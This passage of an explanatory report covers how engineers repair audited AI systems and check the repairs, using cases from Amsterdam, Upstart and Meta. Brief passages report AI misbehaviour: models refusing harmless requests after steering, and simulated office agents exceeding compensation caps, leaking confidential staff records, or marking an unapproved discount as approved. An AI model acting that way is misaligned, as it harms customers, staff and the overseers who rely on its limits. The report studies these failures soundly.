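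Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this requirement will start to apply to uses such as hiring in December 2027, the later date that the Commission had proposed. The article does not specify which records would answer a particular question, so a company could comply and still be unable to trace what its agent did.

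## What can go wrong when engineers change the system?

Once engineers have a likely cause, they can switch the system off, filter its outputs, or move a cut-off. These repairs are quick and easy to undo, but they usually leave the cause in place. To address the cause itself, engineers can change the training data, retrain the model with a fairness constraint, or try to remove something it has learned. These changes may also damage behaviour that worked before, a problem engineers call a regression.

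### Withdrawals, filters and cut-offs

An organisation can withdraw a system without knowing what is wrong with it. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that some people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for Americans on low incomes. One of them asked the state to turn it off and go back to human assessment, and nobody in the state could explain the cut. According to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), the state gave up the algorithm three years later, after a court ruled against it. Of the 40 disputed algorithms in the study, their owners had dropped 24, and 16 were still in use.

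A company that withdraws a system loses whatever the system did well. It can lose less by withdrawing the system only from the cases the system handles badly, as crime laboratories are supposed to do with DNA software, but then the company has to know which cases those are.

A filter checks each output before anyone acts on it, without changing the model. The company in the hypothetical hiring example could send every rejected application with an employment gap to a recruiter. This is quick to set up, but it adds work for as long as the tool runs, and recruiters may have the same bias as the tool. Automatic filters on chatbots avoid the extra work, but they tend to miss harmful answers with unusual wording and to block harmless answers that resemble harmful ones. For example, a filter that blocks the names of dangerous drugs might also stop a nurse from checking a dose.

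Moving a cut-off is almost as easy. Suppose the hiring company lowers the score that applicants need, and the tool now selects 110 of the 200 applicants from group A (55%) and 24 of the 50 from group B (48%). The impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.87, and the company has to hold 15 more interviews per round. This works only if many applicants from group B scored just below the old cut-off. The tool still lowers scores for employment gaps, so applicants with long gaps may still have no chance.

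Lowering the cut-off only for group B, so that 25 of its 50 applicants get through, could bring the ratio to 1 with just six extra interviews. But American employers can't do this if the groups are races or sexes, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-offs for them on employment tests.

### Why a fix on one metric can break another

A cut-off also trades one type of error for another. A tool that flags more people will miss fewer of the cases it is looking for, but it will usually flag more people by mistake. When groups differ in how common those cases are, it is generally impossible to equalise all the error rates at once. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed this in 2017 with an identity:

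false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who are true cases. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the tool's flags that are right. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of true cases that the tool misses. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the tool flags.

Suppose a tool checks 1,000 benefit claims from each of two districts, North and South. Half of North's claims contain errors, and 30% of South's do. In each district, the tool misses 30% of the claims with errors, and 70% of the claims it flags do contain errors.

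In North, the tool catches 350 of the 500 claims with errors. Since 70% of its flags are right, it must also flag 150 correct claims, or 30% of the 500 there. In South, it catches 210 of the 300 claims with errors and wrongly flags 90 of the 700 correct ones, or about 13%. The tool's flags are equally reliable in both districts, and it misses the same share of errors, but someone who filled in the form correctly is more than twice as likely to be flagged in North as in South.

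The engineers could equalise the false positive rates, but only by making the tool perform worse in another way. They could lower North's rate to South's while keeping 70% of North's flags right, but the tool would then miss 70% of North's errors instead of 30%. Alternatively, they could raise South's rate to North's 30% by having the tool wrongly flag another 120 people in South. Only half of the flags in South would then be right, and nobody in North would be better off.

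The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which errors matter most. An auditor who reports only that the error rates differ leaves that decision to the engineers, who may not realise they are making it.

### Amsterdam's attempt to correct its data

Amsterdam had to make this choice for Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what happened, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on its confidential data.

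Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them. The original model still treated groups differently, and the choice of measure determined which group seemed to be worse off:

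| Measure, original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. These figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. That difference may partly reflect bias, because the city admitted that its staff's judgements about who was "investigation-worthy" were subjective.

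The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose the second measure, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. This measure differs from the false positive rate in Chouldechova's identity, but it leads to the same conflict. In the two-district example, the share would be 15% in North and 9% in South.

In a test on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than those with it, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The test had no consequences for the applicants.

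The city's data scientists responded by reweighting the training data, which means changing how much each record counts in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else. This weakened the connection the model had learned between suspicion and characteristics that were more common among non-Western applicants. Reweighting needs no new records, and the finished model doesn't need applicants' nationalities as an input. But reweighting corrects only for the groups and the measure that the engineers chose, and it can't fix records that are wrong.

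The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The original model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap, which the city had not checked for.

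In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

The system flagged too many people because its cut-off suited the training data, in which more than half of the records were of people worth investigating. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The weights may have overcorrected for a population that differed from the training data, the mix of applicants may have changed, or chance may have played a part in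 such a small pilot.

Amsterdam stopped the Smart Check project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on it plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. The project's manager had wanted about another year to refine the model. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, lists Smart Check as "out of use" but still includes the earlier claim that it treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

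The city then went back to its caseworkers, although it had found in its own analysis that they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It is therefore hard to say whether stopping made the process fairer. The better argument for stopping is that the model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations and had increased it.

A poor model can improve on several measures of bias at once, for example if engineers correct its labels. Chouldechova's identity rules out equality on every measure when base rates differ, but it doesn't rule out such improvements. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Amsterdam's results are a good reason to check the other measures after a repair, but they don't show that those measures must get worse.

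### How much accuracy should a fairer model cost?

Retraining with a constraint is more direct. A model normally learns by reducing its prediction errors. Engineers can add a penalty for the gap between groups, so that the model learns to reduce both the errors and the gap, or they can train many versions and look for a fairer one that is still accurate enough. Either way, they have to decide how much accuracy to give up. If they aim only to close the gap, the model can do so by making some groups worse off, as in Meta's case.

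Upstart and its monitor could not agree on this. Upstart runs a lending platform whose model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, partly from data about their education. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, worried that using education data would disadvantage Black and Hispanic borrowers. In December 2020 they and Upstart agreed to have the law firm Relman Colfax monitor the model.

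Upstart had already changed how the model used education, grouping colleges by their graduates' incomes instead of their students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average graduate income as other colleges. A college 10% above the average for the first group would therefore count as 10% above the overall average.

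These changes addressed the data that critics had objected to but did not remove all of the disparity. The monitor found no strong evidence that any single input was acting as a proxy for race, but the approval rate for Black applicants was still less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. The monitor treated any ratio below 90% as a disparity that matters in practice.

The monitor then looked for a fairer model by trying different combinations of inputs and settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) concentrates on two alternatives, Model 2 and Model 4:

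| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, on Upstart's own scale | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | Better still; at least 0.9 for every group tested |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

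Upstart earns fees on accepted loans, so either alternative would increase its revenue. The lenders and investors who provide the money would bear most of the losses, but they might take their money elsewhere. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, and the monitor knew they were not. The model overestimated defaults, so some of the people it rejected would have been profitable customers.

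The dispute was about whether 4.8 points mattered. The existing model's error varied across sets of test data, and the monitor estimated that its average error was uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. Upstart had been willing to use a model whose performance might vary by that much, so the monitor regarded any alternative within that range as good enough. That included Model 2 but not Model 4.

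Upstart argued that the two models should be compared directly on the same data. This is the stronger argument statistically. If both models do badly on a difficult set of loans, that variation cancels out in the difference between their scores. Model 2 could therefore be reliably worse by 4.8 points even if both models' scores varied by 10 points. The monitor's range also depends on how much testing the company does. It would shrink to about 5 points with the larger number of tests that Upstart normally ran, although more testing doesn't change how much loss of accuracy a lender can tolerate.

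The monitor's more important point was that a difference can be real but too small to matter. In one experiment, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse than the baseline on loans from the same period as its training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This comparison was imperfect because the monitor had used later data to choose the fairer model's inputs. In another test, Model 2 predicted defaults as well as the existing model did. Its disadvantage seems to have come from being worse at predicting early repayment, which affects investors' profits but doesn't put borrowers in difficulty.

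The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), warns that a company will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model if it insists that the new model be as accurate as the old one. Upstart had tuned its existing model to score well on accuracy, so nearly any alternative would score a little worse. An elaborate search for alternatives could then become "window-dressing".

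Some lenders avoid this argument by setting a limit in advance. For instance, they may accept a 5% loss on their usual measure of accuracy because they would tolerate the same loss in a model already in use. This seems better than either side's rule, since it ties the limit to a loss the company has shown it can tolerate. It wouldn't settle the legal question, though. The monitor thought a court might well accept its standard but acknowledged that a court could also side with Upstart.

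Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations. It also developed its own method, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model measures the disparities and feeds the results back during training. But Upstart planned to use this method to reduce disparities mainly when an approval ratio was below 0.8, and the monitor did not check how well the method worked. The monitor never formally recommended Model 2, because Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished.

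Upstart accepted the monitor's other conditions for an alternative model. The model must not create a significant new disparity for another group, significantly worsen an existing one, or predict risk much less accurately for one group than for another. Amsterdam could have used similar conditions, but they would have helped full-time parents only if the city had thought to test the model's effects on that group.

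### Regressions in language models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples, such as the answers it should have given. It costs far less than training a model from scratch. But a language model uses many of the same weights for unrelated tasks, so examples meant to correct one kind of answer can change others. *Beyond Learning* (2026) points out that an updated model may do worse on tasks the previous version handled reliably, even when its average test scores improve.

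*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) tested several ways of fine-tuning a model to misbehave less after repeated rejection. Every fine-tuned version misbehaved less than the original when given the same conversations to continue. Only two of the methods also reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection caused, by 12.5 and 18.7 percentage points, and both damaged the model's ability to correct errors. A company that measured only that extra misbehaviour would have chosen one of those two methods.

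Repairs for bias can have similar side effects. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried four methods on ten models. One method added an instruction to the prompt, one edited some of the weights, and two altered the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Each repair targeted one kind of bias, such as gender bias, and the researchers also measured bias about race, religion and profession.

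Their test, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence and three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and something irrelevant. A model gets a coherence score for how often it rates at least one of the relevant continuations as more likely than the irrelevant one. Its stereotype score is how often it prefers the stereotype to the opposite, and the ideal is 50%. The test combines the two:

overall score = coherence × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) ÷ 50

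Suppose a model has a coherence score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60, which gives 72 overall. A repair brings the stereotype score to a perfect 50 but reduces coherence to 70. The model now shows no bias on this test, but its overall score has fallen to 70.

Chand and colleagues found that the repairs sometimes reduced the bias they targeted but frequently increased other biases or made the model less coherent. The models were small, with one to seven billion weights, and only 78 of the test's examples concerned religion. The test also measures the probability a model assigns to sentences, which may have little to do with how it would treat a job applicant. The results are a good reason to test for side effects, but they don't show how large they would be in a current commercial model.

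Engineers can also steer a model while it runs by adding a correction to its activations, without changing its weights. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, did this with models that had to choose between using a tool, asking for clarification, answering directly and declining. In one model, steering produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but it also acted on 93 decisions that were already right and made 52 of them wrong. The net figure could hide a serious problem if the people who benefited were not the people who were harmed.

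A decision can also change from one wrong answer to another. For another model, Li and Li compared steering with a simpler adjustment to the scores of the possible actions. The net gains were nearly identical, but of the mistakes each method changed, steering corrected 73% and the simpler method 64%. General test scores can also miss damage from steering. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) found that steering a model to refuse harmful requests could make it refuse many similar but harmless ones, even when its general scores were almost unchanged.

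### Removing what a model has learned

Auditors sometimes find that a model has learned something it shouldn't have, such as private information or a harmful association. The most thorough repair is to delete the relevant training data and retrain the model from scratch. This is extremely expensive for a large language model, and it may still fail if the remaining documents contain the same information.

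"Unlearning" methods adjust a finished model to try to remove specific knowledge, which takes less computing than retraining it without that material. They can remove too much, because knowledge about one subject overlaps with knowledge about others. They can also remove too little, leaving the information in a model that has only learned not to produce it. Someone who tests the model only by asking questions may not be able to tell whether the information is gone.

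Two of the bias repairs that Chand and colleagues tested illustrate the difficulty. To find a "gender direction", the researchers compared the model's activations for pairs such as "He is" and "She is" and worked out the main direction in which they differed. They then subtracted that component as the model ran:

new activations = old activations − the part that lies along the gender direction

This removes one direction, but a model can store the same association in several ways. Chand and colleagues cite work by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, who found that biased concepts tended to remain clustered together after this kind of removal, even though the measured bias was gone.

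Fine-tuning can leave old behaviour in place as well. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models went back to unwanted earlier behaviour when researchers fed activations from the original model into their later layers. The experiment didn't test unlearning, but it is a reason to doubt a company's claim that a model has "forgotten" something if the claim is based on the model no longer mentioning it.

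Information is much easier to delete from a database than from a model's weights. If a company's chatbot looks up customers' addresses in a database, the company can delete an address there and check that it is gone, as long as it also deletes any copies. If the company has trained the model on the addresses, it may have to choose between an expensive retraining and a filter that could miss some of them.

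## How can anyone tell whether a fix has worked?

The obvious check is to repeat the measurement that led to the finding, but a single repeat is weak evidence. Suppose the invented hiring company calculates the impact ratio again for its next 250 applicants. If the fix had done nothing and the tool's true ratio were still 0.76, the new ratio would be at least 0.8 about two times in five by chance, and the company could wrongly conclude that the fix had worked.

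### How much data a before-and-after test needs

Suppose the repair raises the true ratio from 0.76 to 0.85. If group A's selection rate stays at 50%, group B's rises from 38% to 42.5%. To detect that change, the company needs roughly this many group B applicants before the repair, and as many again after it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.38 × 0.62 + 0.425 × 0.575) ÷ (0.425 − 0.38)² ≈ 1,860

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning that a company whose repair did nothing would wrongly conclude one time in 20 that the rate had changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the change if the repair works this well.

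With 50 group B applicants per round, the company would need about 37 rounds before the repair and 37 after it. A comparison of one round before with one round after would have a power of only about 7%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. The figure of 1,860 is a little low, because the formula treats group A's rate as known. If the company also has to estimate that rate, from four times as many applicants, it needs about 2,180 group B applicants in each period.

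Large improvements are much easier to detect. If the repair raised group B's rate to 50%, about 265 group B applicants in each period would be enough. So the company can find out fairly soon whether it has removed the disparity, but it may take years to learn whether it has reduced it modestly. Until then, a result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the repair failed.

Other changes can also be mistaken for the effect of a fix. The company may have advertised the job somewhere new and attracted stronger applicants from group B. Companies also tend to act after an unusually bad result, which is often partly bad luck, so the next result will tend to look better whatever they do.

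### Running the old and new versions side by side

Engineers can avoid much of this trouble by running both versions of the tool on the same applications. Suppose 6% of group B's applicants go from rejected to selected under the new version, and 1.5% go from selected to rejected. The net gain is 4.5 percentage points, as before, but the engineers now only have to show that the gains outnumber the losses. For 80% power, that takes about 290 applicants from group B, or six rounds instead of 74. A change in the mix of applicants can't explain the difference, because both versions assess the same people.

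To compare the two versions on old applications, the company has to keep a working copy of the old one, which not every vendor does. The comparison also covers only the tool's own decisions. It won't show the effect of recruiters overruling the new version more often, or whether a better application form helped.

When people's reactions matter, a company can run the original and repaired versions at the same time on similar groups of people. Outside researchers checked a repair at Meta this way. The company and the US government had written down in advance what would count as success.

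### A fix with a number attached

In 2018 the US housing department accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking the Fair Housing Act through the targeting options it gave advertisers and the way it delivered their housing ads. The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. In the *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing ads and to build what became the Variance Reduction System. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Act, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

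The system deals with a bias that can arise even when an advertiser wants to reach everyone. Each time Meta has space for an ad, it holds an automatic auction between the ads that could fill it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

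The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. If Meta predicts that men will click on an ad for a certain flat more often than women, more men will see it.

The Variance Reduction System changes the bid. Suppose a housing advertiser bids $10 a click, the user has a 2% chance of clicking, and the quality score adds 5 cents. The ad is worth 25 cents and loses to a shoe ad worth 27 cents. If the user seems to belong to a group that has seen too little of the housing ad, the system might multiply the bid by 1.2. The ad is then worth 29 cents and wins. For groups that have seen too much of the ad, the system lowers the bid. The software that decides whether to raise or lower the bid uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of how far the ad's audience has drifted. It doesn't receive the user's race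 or gender.

That measurement compares two sets of proportions. A group's delivery ratio is its share of the ad's impressions, where an impression is one display of the ad to one person. Its eligible ratio is its share of all the impressions, of any ad, that Meta showed in the past 30 days to people who fit the advertiser's targeting. The gap between them is the "variance", which here has nothing to do with the statistical quantity of that name:

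variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each make up half of the eligible impressions, but men get 40% of the ad's impressions and women get 60%, the variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1. One impression in ten would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race with BISG, which uses surnames and places of residence.

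The settlement contained no targets. Meta reported to the Justice Department for several months on how the system was performing, and the two sides agreed on targets only in January 2023. Setting them after this reporting probably helped make them achievable, but it may also have tied them to what Meta's system could already do. The targets are for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. They rose in three stages during 2023, as the Justice Department (2023) told the court. The table shows the first and last stages for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which the department described as the vast majority, next to the results that Guidehouse confirmed in its two *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports (2023, 2024).

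| Limit on variance | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Few audited companies have had to meet such precise requirements. Meta had to report every four months. If it missed a target, it had to explain the likely cause and how it would respond, with up to 30 extra days if the cause was still unclear. After two misses in a row, the government could start a process that might end in court.

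However, the targets don't include a comparison with delivery before the system existed, so the table shows that Meta met them but not how much of the result was due to the repair.

### What the reviewer could check

Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent. For each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Meta gave it the number of eligible and actual impressions per group. Guidehouse recalculated the variances and the coverage, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. This rules out errors in Meta's arithmetic, but the figures would also have matched if Meta had miscounted the impressions.

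Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it tested Meta's calculations by creating artificial users and ads, having Meta process them, and comparing the results with its own. The main difference came from the random noise that Meta adds to its counts of estimated race to protect users' privacy. Without noise, 54.2% of the artificial ads were within the 5% limit. With noise, an average of 32.9% were within it over 30 runs. For one ad, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%, although the underlying data didn't change.

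So the measured variance of a single ad can be badly wrong. On average, though, the noise made the artificial ads look less balanced than they were, which worked against Meta. Guidehouse's 2023 report, relying partly on Meta's own analysis, concluded that this would usually happen. By 2024, Guidehouse had identified exceptions. For example, if many ads were just above a limit, noise could raise coverage by moving some of them below it by chance. Guidehouse checked the real data and found more ads just below the limits than just above them.

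Guidehouse also looked for missing data. Some samples of eligible users were too small, and Meta's calculation left out some impressions, for instance when it didn't know a user's area. Guidehouse worked out the most that these problems could have added to the coverage and found that Meta would still have met its targets. This gives good reason to believe that the calculation was sound.

Guidehouse could not answer other questions. Imana and colleagues point out that it ran no test ads, had little means of checking the counts against Meta's internal records, and received no information about what the ads cost. The Justice Department's agreement entitled Guidehouse to any information it needed to verify the targets, and a court could settle disputes. But the targets covered neither cost nor the number of people reached, so Guidehouse would have had trouble arguing that it needed those figures.

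### An outside test of Meta's system

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once undeclared. Meta can reject real housing ads that advertisers don't declare, so the researchers instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ad ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20.

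The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of an ad's viewers, but it does report their region. The researchers therefore took Black voters from some regions and white voters from others, and used the viewers' regions to work out their race. They sent the two versions of each ad to separate audiences so that the versions wouldn't bid against each other.

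The test had 36 pairs, 18 for race and 18 for gender. Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15. There was less to correct for gender, since 15 of the 18 ads had a variance below 5% even without the system.

With the system on, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more per person reached. The researchers broke the results down by group for the hair product, which they had expected Meta to show mostly to Black women. In four of six pairs, both groups they compared saw less of the ad.

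The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that had the system switched on. This is somewhat circular, because those ads are bound to be fairly close to their own average. The problem is less worrying because a separate check gave similar figures. Of the people Meta had matched to real accounts, 43% were Black and 45% were male, compared with the averages of 42% and 45% that the researchers had used.

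The sizes of the other effects are less certain. The ads were small and ran for only a day, and the system took a few hours to start working. The two audiences in a pair may also have faced different competition from other advertisers. A large housing campaign that runs for a month could have quite different costs.

The researchers then tried a simpler repair. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the total with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In the vast majority of the 36 comparisons, the four campaigns together reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. The researchers acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences. The settlement also stops Meta from letting housing advertisers target people by race, so Meta would have to split the budgets itself, using its estimates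 of users' race. Still, the experiment is good evidence that Meta could have reduced the disparity without losing so much reach.

Meta extended the system to ads for jobs and credit in October 2023, though it had no legal duty to do so. When Imana and colleagues ran the hair ad under different labels, about 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users when they declared it as a housing ad, 55–60% when they declared it as a job or credit ad, and 60–65% when they declared nothing. One ad is limited evidence, but it suggests the repair was much weaker where nobody had set a public target.

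### Was it the right target?

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet the target without giving anyone better access to housing. One reason is that the target counts impressions, not people. If Meta shows a housing ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, both genders get the same number of impressions. The variance is zero if the eligible impressions are also evenly split, yet 99 more men than women have seen the ad. Repeated impressions are useful because people often ignore an ad the first time, but they don't make up for reaching fewer people.

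The target also gives every ad above the minimum size the same weight, so an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million. Up to 19% of the larger ads may exceed the 10% limit for race, and nothing stops Meta from choosing the biggest. In the researchers' sample of nearly 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms, the biggest 19% had 78.9% of the impressions, while a random 19% would have had about 19%. The researchers don't claim that Meta exploits this, and impressions may be spread more evenly across housing ads than political ones. But Guidehouse could have checked this, had the agreement required it. The researchers recommend separate coverage targets for small and large campaigns.

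A further problem is levelling down, or making groups equal by taking something away from the better-off group. Suppose an ad for a flat gets 600 impressions among women and 400 among men, from an evenly split audience. Meta can bring the variance to zero by cutting the women's impressions to 400. This removes 200 opportunities for women to see the flat without giving men any more. The hair ad's results show that this can happen in practice. A rule against reducing total impressions would prevent the crudest form of levelling down.

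Ebadolahi (2025) adds that a target should not depend on how the platform delivered ads in the past, in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for lawyers and enforcement agencies based on the same research. Meta's target does, because its baseline gives more weight to people who have recently seen more ads. If an audience contains equal numbers of men and women, but the men saw twice as many ads last month, a housing ad that gives women only a third of its impressions has a variance of zero. This baseline has some justification, since people who spend more time on Facebook give Meta more chances to show them an ad. But a difference caused by Meta's other choices also counts as fair under this target. Ebadolahi also notes that the system covers only race and gender, although the Fair Housing Act protects other groups too, such as disabled people.

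The Justice Department concluded that the system would substantially reduce the variances, and one of its attorneys said the agreement "sets a new standard for addressing discrimination through machine learning". Meta (2023) was more cautious, calling its changes "early but significant". In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote that approaches to fairness were still evolving but the company could not wait for a consensus.

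That is a reasonable defence of starting with an imperfect target. A vaguer promise to deliver ads fairly would have been much harder to enforce, and the outside test found that the system did what the settlement required. It is a weaker defence of keeping the same target for years. Meta built the system to reduce a particular number, and Guidehouse checked that number. The losses in reach and the extra costs were found only because the researchers measured things the system was not designed to improve. Anyone verifying a repair should include at least one such measure.

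### After June 2026

Meta's duties under the settlement and the government's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations were both due to expire with the settlement on 27 June 2026. The two sides could ask the court to change the agreement, but neither seems to have announced an extension or said whether the system is still running.

Public information had become scarce well before then. The latest of the five reviewer reports on the Justice Department's case page dates from October 2024 and was revised that December. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded in September 2026 that Meta's help pages still gave special instructions for housing ads. Meta therefore still seems to treat these ads as a separate category, but it could do that without adjusting any bids.

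If advertisers can still run the same ad with and without the housing label, outsiders could repeat the paired test without waiting for an announcement. Running all 36 pairs at the original budgets would cost $1,440 in advertising.

### Testing a repair on fresh cases

Engineers naturally use the cases in an auditor's report to develop a repair, but those cases are then poor evidence that the repair works. For example, a developer might train a chatbot on the 50 questions it answered badly. The chatbot may then answer those 50 well but still fail when the same questions are worded differently.

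Engineers can mistake luck for a successful fix even if they don't train the tool on the test data. Suppose the hiring company tries 20 versions of its tool on the same 50 applicants from group B. Like the original, every version selects 38% of group B in the long run, but each picks different people. By luck, the best of the 20 will typically select about 25 of these 50 applicants. If it still selects 50% of group A, its impact ratio will be about 1, and the engineers will choose it. With new applicants, the ratio will drop back to around 0.76. Real versions of a tool resemble each other more than this, so the false improvement would usually be smaller, but it grows with the number of versions the engineers try.

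Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested repairs on fresh cases. They studied systems in which several AI agents share office work, and they built five simulated workplaces, each prone to a different failure:

- Several customer-service agents each pay a customer compensation within their own limits, but together they exceed the company's cap.
- A reviewer accepts a powerful manager's false claim that a supplier caused an incident.
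- A discount that nobody has approved becomes "approved" as agents pass summaries to one another.
- An agent with access to confidential staff records gives details to someone who isn't allowed to see them.
- A contract goes to a confident reviewer instead of the one who has the relevant policy documents.

One AI agent, the auditor, read the record of events, traced the failure to a particular step and wrote down what a repair would have to achieve. A second agent changed the workflow. For the confidential records, for example, it attached the original requester's permissions to the request. A third agent reviewed the change and could send it back, and the repair for the powerful manager took four rounds to pass. The researchers then ran each repaired workplace 20 times with new identities and had the auditor examine the results.

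The targeted failure occurred in 3 of the 100 new runs, and all three cases involved the discount. It occurred in 44 of the 100 records the auditor originally examined. The researchers had deliberately chosen those records to include a certain mix of failures and successes, so the drop from 44% to 3% doesn't measure how much the repairs reduced the failure rate.

The study's main experiments, which used ten AI models, are a better guide to how common the failures were. Agents broke the compensation cap in 78% of runs, disclosed confidential details in 78%, and sent the contract to the wrong reviewer in 62%. If the model in the retest had originally failed at anything like those rates, 20 runs without a failure would be very unlikely to be luck. For the discount, however, a wrong status reached the customer in 25% of the original runs and 15% of the repaired ones, and 20 runs are far too few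 to tell those rates apart. Even 20 runs with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

Ma and colleagues also checked that the repaired workplaces still did their jobs, since an agent that never answers can't disclose anything. The agents answered all 20 requests involving staff records and completed both required parts of all 20 incident reports. The repaired workflow also escalated all 20 defective contracts, but this check was less demanding, because a workflow that escalated every contract would have scored just as well. A better test would include some sound contracts.

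The fresh audits produced 30 findings about things other than a return of the targeted failure. On review, 14 were related risks, 14 were ordinary operational failures and two were only leads. Repeating only the original test would have missed them all. Many of these problems may have existed before the repairs, since the auditor had also reported something in 33 of the 56 original records that lacked the targeted failure.

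The new runs had new identities, but they took place in the same five simulated workplaces. The same auditor that had diagnosed the failures also looked for them again, so any blind spot it had the first time probably remained. A real company would face situations that nobody had simulated. Amsterdam's repaired welfare model, for instance, did well in tests before its bias reversed on live applications.

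The hiring company's simplest precaution is to set some applications aside before the engineers start work and have someone else run the final comparison on them. It should also repeat the comparison on applicants who arrive after the release. If the repair fails and the engineers adjust it in response, they have in effect learned from those cases and need new ones for the next check. Each comparison needs about 290 group B applicants and only 50 apply per round, so each further attempt means waiting another six rounds.

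## What is different when the audited system is a frontier model?

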